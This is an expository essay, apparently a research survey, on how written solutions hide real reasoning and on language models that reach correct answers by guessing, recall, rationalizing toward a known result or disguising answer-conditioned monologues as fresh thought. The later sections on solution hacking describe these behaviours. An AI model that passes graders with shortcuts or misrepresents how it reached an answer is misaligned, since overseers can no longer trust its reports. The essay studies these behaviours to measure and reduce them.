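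Some mathematicians wanted to know more about the thinking that a written solution leaves out. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya observed that finished mathematics looks like a purely deductive science, while mathematics in the making looks more like an experimental one. He thought students should see both. In the same year, Jacques Hadamard published *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, a study of how mathematicians get their ideas.

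In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) quote Hadamard's account, taken from a later collection, of being woken abruptly by a noise and immediately seeing a solution he had long searched for, "without the slightest instant of reflection on my part". The solution took a different approach from any he had tried. They also quote Henri Poincaré, who was boarding an omnibus in Coutances when he realised that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea.

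If these recollections are accurate, the experts didn't have access to all of their z's. Poincaré could have written down every thought he remembered and still have left a gap at the most important point. But people repeat these anecdotes because they are remarkable, so experiments are needed to find out how much ordinary problem-solvers can report.

### What people can report about their own thinking

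Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their view, someone who explains a decision relies on a general theory about what would plausibly cause it. The explanation can be correct, but only in the way that an onlooker's guess can be.

Their best evidence on problem-solving was an experiment Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. Most people couldn't find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. People then typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

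Maier then asked how the idea had come. Participants often gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly under a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord. Everyone who saw it credited it and denied that the real hint had helped. The professor's account is a coherent story that ends in the right answer, which is also what a reader expects from a reference solution.

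In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Pairs of this kind raised the frequency of the expected words, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

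Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their evidence on problem-solving was limited to anecdotes and one series of experiments with a single spatial puzzle, which may be unusually hard to describe in words. A 1981 reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called their review of earlier research selective and argued that their participants may have been responding to what the experimental situation seemed to demand.

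*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when verbal reports should be reliable. In their model, a person can report what passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head could report the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765, because they briefly attend to each of these. But someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the answer, 7, because it comes straight from long-term memory with no intermediate step.

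As people practise a task, they carry out more of its steps without holding the intermediate results in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to compiling a computer program, after which the steps run about ten times faster. Experts have practised the most, so they may find it hard to explain how they solve the problems they are best at.

Ericsson and Simon also separate thinking aloud from explaining. Voicing thoughts may slow a person down a little, but it shouldn't change the course of their thinking. Asking for reasons changes the task, because the person has to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon attribute the inaccurate reports in earlier research to questions about information the participants had never attended to, which forced them to infer an answer. The reports about Maier's hint may be an example, although the participants'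 preference for the useless hint suggests they couldn't tell when they were inferring.

A reference solution is a poor record of thought because its author writes it afterwards, to explain the answer to somebody else. Timing alone affects how much of the thinking gets recorded. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision produced more material, and revealed more of the steps in between, than people who reported afterwards.

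Some of the few counts of what experts leave out come from surgery. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck, and compared the lessons with a list of steps drawn up with the help of structured interviews. On average, the experts omitted 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Even when interviewers prompted them for more, they described only 66% of the steps, up from 44%. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues found that surgeons describing another emergency operation from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

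These studies involved only a few surgeons describing a manual skill aloud, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to mathematics. A proof must include enough steps to convince its reader, but it can leave out its author's decisions. The windmill proof works without explaining why anyone would count the points on each side instead of studying the outline.

Physics teachers also seem to leave decisions out of their written solutions, even when they value explaining them. In *TA-designed vs. research-oriented problem solutions* (2016), teaching assistants said a solution should explain the reasoning behind its choices because this makes it easier to follow. But none of them clearly stated the goal of each sub-problem in their own solutions.

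Recording people while they think has become cheaper. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They used software to transcribe and annotate the recordings. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people working on 30 problems that needed no special knowledge. Of these, 507 ended in a correct solution, and 836 ended in an incorrect one and so would be left out of a collection of reference solutions.

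Such recordings contain information that answers alone don't. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) used software to search for models of how people make decisions. Using think-aloud transcripts as well as the decisions, the software found models that predicted behaviour better and had a different structure than those it found from decisions alone. This gives some support to Ericsson and Simon, since after-the-fact stories would be less likely to help. But the two large collections come from ordinary volunteers doing fairly accessible tasks, and they don't show how an expert solves a problem like the windmill.

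### Asking experts to write their thinking down

One remedy is to ask experts to include their thinking when they write solutions. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 50 problems, mostly at high-school competition level. The writers were volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. The team published their solutions as the dataset Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning.

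The volunteers produced the solutions in four rounds. In the first, they documented their thought process in great detail and were instructed not to copy the style of reasoning models. The second added headings for the phases of a search, such as "Let's consider a straightforward approach" and "But wait…". The third added a section on special cases, an idea from teaching, where students often understand a problem better after solving a much simpler version.

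The fourth round addressed the issue that Xiang and colleagues describe. Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write a solution after solving the problem informally, and tend to state conclusions before the steps that support them. A model's trace might instead show that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral. The team therefore rearranged the steps in the human solutions into the order in which someone might discover them.

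They tested each version by training Qwen2.5-32B on it. Qwen2.5-32B is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. For comparison, they trained the same model on 50 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote for the same problems. Each trained model attempted each of 256 competition problems 64 times. Pass@1 is the average share of correct answers over the 64 attempts. Maj@64 is the share of problems on which the most common of the 64 answers was correct.

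| Training material | Pass@1 | Maj@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, round 1 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human solutions, round 2 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human solutions, round 3 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human solutions, round 4 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Round 4, after editing by a language model with examples to follow | 10.03% | 15.62% |
| 50 reasoning-model traces with correct answers | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| 50 reasoning-model traces with incorrect answers | 21.21% | 33.59% |

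The human solutions barely helped the model. The untrained base model scored 5.38% when Du and colleagues put 20 worked examples in its prompt, about the same as after training on the first round of solutions. Three rounds of revision, each meant to bring the text closer to real thinking, didn't raise the score.

The experiment measures how useful a text is for training one particular base model, so it can't show that the volunteers failed to capture their thinking or that human thinking is a poor model for machines. A perfect transcript of human thought might have scored just as badly. Nobody recorded the volunteers as they solved the problems, so there was nothing to compare their write-ups with.

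Other results in the same paper suggest that the score doesn't depend only on how closely the solutions resemble human thought. A language model edited the fourth-round solutions, cutting their average length from 3,171 tokens, or pieces of words, to 1,367. The edited text contained less of what the volunteers had written, but pass@1 more than doubled. Traces with incorrect answers worked as well as traces with correct ones, which suggests that the base model learned a way of working more than any particular argument. Removing the ten most frequent catchphrases, such as "but wait", barely changed the result, so the model wasn't just learning catchphrases.

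Du and colleagues suspect that consistency matters. Several people wrote the human solutions, each in their own style, while one model wrote all 50 traces. QwQ and the base model also come from the same developer, so the traces may have been unusually easy for the base model to imitate.

The training settings also favoured the traces, because the team chose the settings that worked best for the 50 reasoning-model traces and then used them for every dataset. The score after training on these traces was 19.29%, but it fell to 6.52% with a learning rate ten times higher and to 8.53% with one ten times lower. It is not known how the human solutions would have done with settings chosen for them. When the team trained two smaller models of the same family on the traces, one scored below the comparison model, a much larger model specialised in mathematics, and the other scored barely above it. The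 advantage of the traces therefore depends on which model is trained on them.

Another experiment also found that polished human solutions make poor training material. Mendes and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directly on solutions to 417 older AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The model then did worse on new problems than it had before the training. Mendes and colleagues blame the same two omissions as in the windmill proof, the steps that experts skip and the lack of visible search.

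### Reconstructing the missing thoughts by machine

When experts can't easily supply the missing thoughts, a language model can write some. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat all human writing as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini expand mathematical web pages by inserting, between passages, the background knowledge and reasoning the author might have relied on. A small model that continued its training on the expanded text scored 25.4% on MATH, compared with 5.74% after training on the original text.

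Most of that gain didn't require any inferred thoughts. Training on step-by-step paraphrases brought the score to 19.4%, so about 14 of the 20 points came from rewriting alone. The other six are evidence that the inserted material was useful, but not that it resembled the original authors' thoughts. It may not have, since Ruan and colleagues describe the insertions as consistent and clean, and the search for a hard proof is rarely like that.

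Other projects apply the idea more widely. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds generated thinking after each document, so the thinking is more like a reader's notes than an author's drafts. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) starts from finished software and reconstructs the planning, the order in which the programmer wrote the files, and the use of tools.

Mendes and colleagues found that when a model fills in the reasoning behind a solution it has been given, it often forces a calculation towards the known result instead of deriving it. In one of their examples, the model derives a value with an irrational part and then drops that part because the expert's answer doesn't have one. They call this a "rationalization shortcut". The step from x = −827 to x = 73 in the first section looks much like this, although the model there had not been given a solution.

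Access to the solution also affects the search. When Mendes and colleagues gave a reasoning model the expert's solution, its traces contained fewer self-corrections and often mentioned the solution despite instructions not to. They reduced the problem by having two copies of the model write each trace together. One copy is given only the question and proposes each next token. The other is also given the expert's solution, and replaces a proposed token only if it assigns that token too low a probability. The resulting traces keep more of the model's normal way of working while still heading towards the expert's solution.

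They then trained the student model to avoid rationalizing. They gave another copy of the model only a list of the expert's intermediate results, so it tended to jump from one result to the next, and they penalised the student for resembling that copy. Training this way on fewer than 1,000 expert solutions raised pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct, by up to 31%. Plain imitation gave higher scores on the practice problems but lower scores on new ones, as expected if the model had learned the shortcuts.

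Some reconstructions are written to hide their origin. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) includes a prompt containing the question, the reference answer, and instructions to write a first-person monologue. The model must use the answer "privately" and write as if it were seeing the problem for the first time. The output may be good training material, but it is worthless as evidence of how anyone solved the problem. A reader who didn't know about the prompt couldn't tell that the monologue was written with the answer in hand.

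The difficulty is greater when the expert had no verbal thoughts. *LeAct* (2026) takes "silent" experts, such as a poker program that chooses its moves by numerical calculation, and has a language model write reasoning for them. A filter then checks the reasoning against the program's moves. A poker program has no verbal reasoning to recover, although the paper describes the method as recovering a reasoning trace that the expert "cannot articulate". The filter can show that the reasoning fits the move, but different reasons can fit the same move, just as striking out the sixes in 16/64 and dividing top and bottom by 16 both give 1/4.

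Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose a stricter check, which they haven't yet tested. They observe that it is usually easier to extract the idea from a known solution than to find it unaided, but they recognise the danger of hindsight bias, where an idea only makes sense to someone who has seen the solution. For problems where a program can verify solutions, they would give each extracted idea to a solver that can't see the original solution and keep the ideas that most often lead to success. "Start with a line that halves the points" would probably pass because it helps a solver a great deal, even though a person starting from scratch has no reason to think of it.

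All of these checks test whether a reconstructed thought is useful or consistent with the result. Testing whether it resembles real thinking requires comparing it with recordings of real people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) did this for students working with a tutoring program. A model generated a student's next remark from what the student had done so far, and the researchers compared it with what the student actually said. The paper's subtitle describes the generated remarks as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

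### What a reference solution can certify

A sound reference solution shows that the reference answer is right and that at least one valid path leads to it from the question, regardless of how the solution was found. The windmill proof would be just as valid if its author had first spent a week on convex hulls or had come across the idea by chance.

Even this much depends on the solution being sound, and it is easy to check the wrong part. One problem in Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning asks for all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². Du and colleagues give the final answer as (x, y, z) = (|2a² − b²|k, 2abk, (2a² + b²)k), where a and b have no common factor, b is odd and k is any integer. With a = b = k = 1, this gives (1, 2, 3), which is a solution because 1 + 8 = 9. Substituting the formula into the equation shows that it always gives solutions, but not that it gives all of them. It misses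 (−1, 2, 3), for example, because x and z always have the same sign as k in the formula. The answer is therefore complete only if signs don't matter.

A reference solution's author may not have found the answer by the steps it lists. They may have worked backwards from the result, or guessed it from small cases and proved it later. Other solvers don't have to follow those steps either, as the shortcut for the two trains showed.

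This difference affects how a grader should use a reference solution. Suppose a model's trace for the windmill problem begins with two pages on the convex hull, an approach the model then abandons. The model next counts the points on each side of the line in a few drawings and finds that the count never changes. Little of this matches the reference solution, so almost every step would lower the trace's score on a measure like THINK-Bench's precision. Yet the trace may contain a complete and valid argument, along with the kind of search that Xiang and colleagues attribute to the successful contestants.

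Another model might begin with the line that halves the points and match the reference solution sentence by sentence. Its argument would be valid if the reference solution is. But the proof has been online for years, so the match would not show whether the model found the idea in a hidden trace or reproduced a text from its training data.

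## How can faulty reasoning end in a correct answer?

A model that reproduces the windmill proof from memory at least writes down a valid argument. Other correct answers come with a faulty argument or none, like the pupil's 1/4 for 16/64. They can arise in several ways, including lucky guesses and false rules. A lucky guess rarely works twice, but a false rule that gives correct answers on one test may well do so on the next.

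### Guessing when few answers are possible

On a question with six options, a model that guesses at random is right one time in six. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a test of 200 new olympiad-level problems. In 104 of them, the model chooses from six options, such as ≥, < or "none of the above", to say how two expressions compare. Always choosing the most common answer would score 26.0% on these problems and 18.0% on the whole test, so this strategy must also get about nine of the other 96 problems right, even though they ask for a constant and offer no options.

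Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, had people read the reasoning behind such choices. In one task, a model read a short story and a proposed answer to a question about it, then judged whether the answer was true or false. When the proposed answer was true, Gemma 7B, a small model, got 99.33% right, but its reasoning was correct in only 30.67% of cases. Gemma answered "true" to nearly everything, so it got only 19.00% right when the proposed answer was false.

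Multiple-choice options can also lead a model from a wrong result to the correct answer without any guessing. A model whose calculation is slightly off may choose the correct option because it is the nearest. If the correct option is "Something else", any wrong result that isn't listed leads to it. When "Something else" was always correct on the story questions, GPT-4o chose it 83.67% of the time but reasoned correctly in only 41.81% of cases. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about newer ones.

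### Recalling an answer

The problem may have been in the model's training data. To test for this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a model the first part of a problem, for example 60% of the text, and lets it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed word for word 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. It completed almost none of the problems published after its training data ended. The paper also counts how often the continuation contains the correct answer, even though the model was given only part of the question.

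This test can flag problems a model has never seen, because some endings are easy to predict. Many AIME problems end by asking for m + n. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that models given 80% of the text exactly completed 6.2% of the 2026 AIME problems, which none of them could have seen. Predictable endings are a less plausible explanation for the 54.6% completion rate from a shorter opening, especially when the same model completed almost none of the new problems.

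A model can recall an answer and still write out steps that look like a fresh solution. In an example from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model received only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the correct answer with a full chain of thought. Such a chain may be valid, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve a different problem.

Recall also has a weaker form, in which the model has seen many similar problems but not this one. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. This is not clearly distinct from ordinary learning, since people also practise until they can solve routine problems without much thought.

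### Stopping at the first answer that fits

A pupil asked for the positive solution of x² + x = 12 tries 1, 2 and 3, finds that 3 works, and stops. The answer is right, but on x² + 6 = 5x the pupil would stop at 2 and miss 3. Trying numbers is legitimate as long as the pupil also has a reason why nothing else fits. For the first equation, the reason is that x² + x keeps growing as x grows, for positive x.

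*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example. The problem asks for all functions f with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y) for all real numbers x and y. The model proposes to "test simple forms", finds that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as its answer. The answer is correct, but the model gives no argument that there are no other solutions.

The missing argument takes only a few lines. Putting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), so the original equation becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²). It follows that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Now work out f((x + 1)²) in two ways:

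f((x + 1)²) = (x + 1) f(x + 1) = (x + 1)(f(x) + f(1))

f((x + 1)²) = f(x² + 2x + 1) = x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1)

Setting these equal leaves f(x) = x f(1), which is kx with k = f(1).

In chemistry, models often recall a candidate answer from memory. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model thought of thallium sulphate, checked that its metal content matched, and answered. It never ruled out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%) by calculating their figures.

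### Generalising from a few cases

If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. A solver who concludes that the maximum doubles with each added point will get the right answer for five points but the wrong one for six, where the maximum is 31.

One of the IneqMath problems shows how testing a few cases can eliminate most of the options in a multiple-choice question. For positive numbers with abc = 1, the model has to compare (b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c with √a + √b + √c + 3. At a = b = c = 1, both sides equal 6, which eliminates < and >. At a = 4, b = 1, c = 1/4, the left side is 14.875 and the right side is 6.5, which eliminates ≤ and =. Only ≥ and "none of the above" remain, and ≥ is correct. A model can narrow six options to two this way without giving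 any reason why the inequality should hold in general.

Sheng and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for conclusions that rested only on examples like these. Averaged across models, the judge found them in 59.7% of solutions, including those with wrong answers. The rate varied greatly between models and was only 6.5% for OpenAI's o3. Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators read models' solutions to olympiad problems. The evaluators found both proof by example and trial and error more often when a problem asked for a final answer, which a solver can guess and test. On other problems, the models more often invented facts or proposed a method without justifying it.

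A guess from examples can also be well informed. The research organisation Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 raw traces from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, on FrontierMath problems. In one, the model formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the 13 traces with correct answers, although more often the model solved the problem as intended. Mathematicians also form conjectures this way, but one reviewer said the model fell short of them because it didn't then try to prove what it had found.

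### Errors that cancel or disappear

One mistake can cancel another. A pupil working out 5 − (3 − 7) might get 4 for the bracket instead of −4, then add it instead of subtracting it, and still reach the correct answer, 9. Perhaps more often, an error doesn't affect the answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) includes a trace that places Mount Everest in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, but the model then drops these claims and correctly answers "Mount Everest".

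Marking rules can also let errors through. Ren and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 5% of the reference answer, which is sensible for physics, where rounding differs. But a model that leaves out an effect worth 3% of the total will also be marked correct.

### Benny's rules

Striking out matching digits gives the right answer for so few fractions that only an unlucky choice of questions would reward it. But a school programme can reward false rules even when nobody has chosen the questions badly. In *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, Erlwanger (1973) interviewed a 12-year-old he called Benny, whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Benny had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI) since second grade. Pupils worked through the material alone, an aide marked their answers against a key, and they needed a score of 80% to 85%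 to move on.

Benny had one rule for both adding and multiplying decimals. He ignored the decimal points, worked with whole numbers, and gave the result as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This is correct for multiplication, where it gives .7 × .5 = .35 and 8 × .4 = 3.2, but wrong for addition, where it gave him .3 + .4 = .07. If he had been tested only on multiplication, his answers would not have shown that he didn't understand why the rule worked or when it failed.

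Some of Benny's other rules were almost useless. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and then placed the decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5. He can't have passed many tests on conversions with this rule. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match the answer key, which he called "a wild goose chase". Erlwanger's evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it doesn't show how many of Benny's marks came from rules that happened to work and how many came from matching the key.

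The answer key also misled Benny by rejecting correct answers. He knew that 2/4 and 1/2 were equal, but he lost the mark if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2. He concluded that different-looking answers were often the same and that his own were right whether or not they matched the key, so being marked wrong taught him little.

Erlwanger worked with Benny twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny could now convert 29/10 to 2.9, but he still got .07 for .3 + .4. A tape measure did trouble him, because it gave him a way to check his rule without the answer key. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm. He knew their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

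Erlwanger concluded that IPI's testing "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found that 79 of 311 references to the study in later publications used it to argue that correct answers don't imply understanding. Because the study is about one boy, it can show that this happens but not how common it is.

### A study of shortcuts in difficult science problems

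Ren and colleagues tried to measure how common it is in language models. They use the term "solution hacking" for a solution that has the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces the skill the problem is meant to test with a shortcut. The shortcut must be one that experts wouldn't accept as a suitable method, and the solution must fail to establish the answer independently. To decide whether a solution qualifies, they ask three questions:

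1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the skill in question, or is it just a different legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They sort the shortcuts into five types and a remainder:

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerical search | Finding a root by repeated calculation when the problem calls for a derivation |
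| Enumeration | Trying candidates and stopping at the first that fits |
| Pattern guessing | Seeing 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessing a formula based on the golden ratio |
| Formula guessing | Recalling that a certain hanging elastic rope forms a parabola, instead of deriving it |
| Answer guessing | Thinking of thallium sulphate and checking only that |
| Other | Dropping a condition and solving the easier problem |

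A technique can be acceptable in one problem and a hack in another. Searching every possibility is fine, and so is citing a standard theorem.

The study's main mathematical example doesn't fit this definition well. The problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six until the product matched. Ren and colleagues object that the model verified only that its candidate matched the given product. But a whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order, so if the six numbers are prime and their product is right, no other answer is possible. The search is therefore arguably a complete proof, and "hack" can only mean here that the model didn't use the intended skill.

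Not every hacked solution is a false positive, and solutions without hacks can also contain errors. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found no errors in 14.7% of the hacked solutions and at least one error in 53.0% of those without hacks. The checker makes mistakes, but the results suggest that shortcuts and false steps are largely separate problems.

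### How often the study found shortcuts

To calibrate their judge, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, written by three leading models of the time. Each solution was labelled by one expert, who later reviewed the label. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions, but this doesn't show how often shortcuts normally occur, because the team deliberately included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

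The final judge was a panel of three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which decided by majority. The panel received the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judged its own work, so when one of the three had written the solution, the other two both had to agree. The panel matched the experts' judgments 75.4% of the time, while calling every solution clean would have matched them about 65% of the time.

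The team then used the panel on 3,528 solutions by 11 models to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and on 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. The panel flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct answer.

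Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test that asks for formulas, and 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas. Later GPT and Gemini versions took fewer shortcuts than earlier ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than 4.7.

The share of correct answers that the panel flagged is the more relevant figure for false positives. It was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%, and highest for GPT-4.1, at 44.1%. Both extremes need some caution. Gemini was on the panel, so its solutions were flagged only if both of the other judges voted to flag them. GPT-4.1 answered only about a tenth of the problems correctly, so its 44.1% is based on roughly 30 answers.

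### Is the judge's count a lower bound?

Against the experts' labels, the panel caught 63 of 103 hacked solutions, or 61%, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean ones, or 17%. Because it missed more than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds. That depends on how many hacked solutions there are to miss. If the same error rates held everywhere, the flagged share would be:

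flagged share = 0.61 × (true share) + 0.17 × (1 − true share)

For GPT-5.5, the panel flagged 21% of correct answers. Solving the equation gives a true share of about 9%, so the reported figure would be more than double the true one. For the 37.4% reported on Humanity's Last Exam, the equation gives about 46%, so the reported figure would be too low. The two effects cancel out when the share is about 30%.

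But the error rates can't be the same everywhere. With a 17% false-alarm rate, the panel would have flagged about 17% of the easy solutions even if all of them were clean, but it flagged only 2.2%. Gemini's 8.2% is also too low to fit the equation. The labelled sample probably exaggerates both rates because it contains so many solutions that the earlier judge had flagged, and a second judge is likely to flag many of the same ones, rightly or wrongly.

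Ren and colleagues separately corrected for this oversampling, using the earlier judge and the three models whose solutions the experts labelled. The estimated rate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry, although in chemistry that judge agreed with the experts barely more than chance would predict. The correction supports the view that the judge undercounts shortcuts in these models' work as a whole. It doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, so a figure such as GPT-5.5's 21% could still be too high or too low.

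### Telling models to derive the answer or abstain

Ren and colleagues also tested what happens when models are forbidden to use shortcuts. They gave the three panel models the same hard problems with a standard prompt and with four stricter ones. All four stricter prompts let the model say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The "guardrail" prompt states that only a derivation earns credit, but it allows an exhaustive search where that is the proper method. The strictest prompt, "pre-commit", requires the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and abstain if any key step is a guess.

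| Prompt | Correct | Correct, no shortcut flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the pre-commit prompt, the strictest one, accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Answers with a flagged shortcut account for 4.8 points of the drop, and answers that the panel considered clean account for the other 3.4. The prompt therefore also removed some sound work, especially in physics, where the clean share fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The guardrail prompt removed fewer shortcuts but no clean answers overall.

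The stricter prompt raised the share of correct answers without a flagged shortcut from 84% to 94%, which made a correct answer better evidence of a derivation. Accuracy on the questions the models chose to answer rose much less, from 41.5% under the standard prompt to 43%.

Some of the improvement may be in how the model writes its derivations, not in how it finds its answers. The team based the prompts and the judge on the same expert labels, so the prompts describe what the judge checks for. The judge sees only the text, so it may not detect a model that guesses its answer and then writes a derivation around it, like the pupil who struck out the sixes in private and wrote down a division.

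Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the answers they guessed, the clean share would have risen once guessing was forbidden. It hardly changed on the hard problems as a whole, but on contest mathematics it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required proof that the answer was the only possible one. Under the standard prompt, the models had to show their reasoning but not prove anything, so at least some of their shortcuts may have replaced derivations they could have given.

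## How often do graders find errors behind correct answers?

Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts and false steps are largely separate problems, so a count of shortcuts doesn't show how often a correct answer comes with an error. To measure that, graders have to read solutions with correct answers and mark the errors. People and language models have done this for school arithmetic, olympiad problems, physics and medicine. The share of solutions with errors ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, and much of that range arises because graders counted different things as errors.

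### More errors on harder problems

The best-known audit, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024), used problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, all now old, wrote the solutions. The team chose equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect answers, and three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics checked each one. The annotators marked the earliest step that contained an error, or passed the whole solution. Errors included miscalculations, invalid deductions and missing justifications on which the solution's validity depended.

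The annotators hesitated to judge solutions when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to keep checking every step. When the first three annotators disagreed about a solution, a fourth and a fifth checked it too. The team discarded the solution if no three of the five gave the same verdict, which happened with about 30% of the solutions.

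Among the remaining solutions with correct answers, the annotators found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K (7 of 200), 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (259 of 500). Every model had higher rates on the harder problems, and no model was much worse than the others.

These figures are probably too low, because faulty solutions were more likely than clean ones to be discarded because annotators didn't agree. Three annotators had to pick the same step to agree that a solution was faulty, but they only had to find no errors to agree that it was clean. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators were unanimous on 47.8% of the solutions that ended up as faulty and 80.1% of those that ended up as clean. However, an annotator thinking of one method may mark a valid step from another method as wrong, which would make the figures too high.

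If the problems are simple enough, a program can check traces without relying on anyone's judgement, which avoids this disagreement. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) did this for models trained specially on synthetic school-style word problems. The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose with difficulty, from 0.5% on problems that took 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Because the models and problems were artificial, these percentages don't carry over to commercial models.

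### Asking for a proof

The annotators of ProcessBench looked for bad steps. A stricter question is whether a solution with the correct answer proves it.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. In four weeks, the judges graded 5,062 proofs by six leading models of the time, on 1,010 problems. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, using written guidelines on acceptable omissions to avoid grading too harshly. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible issues generated by the language model o4-mini. The list did not include a verdict on the proof.

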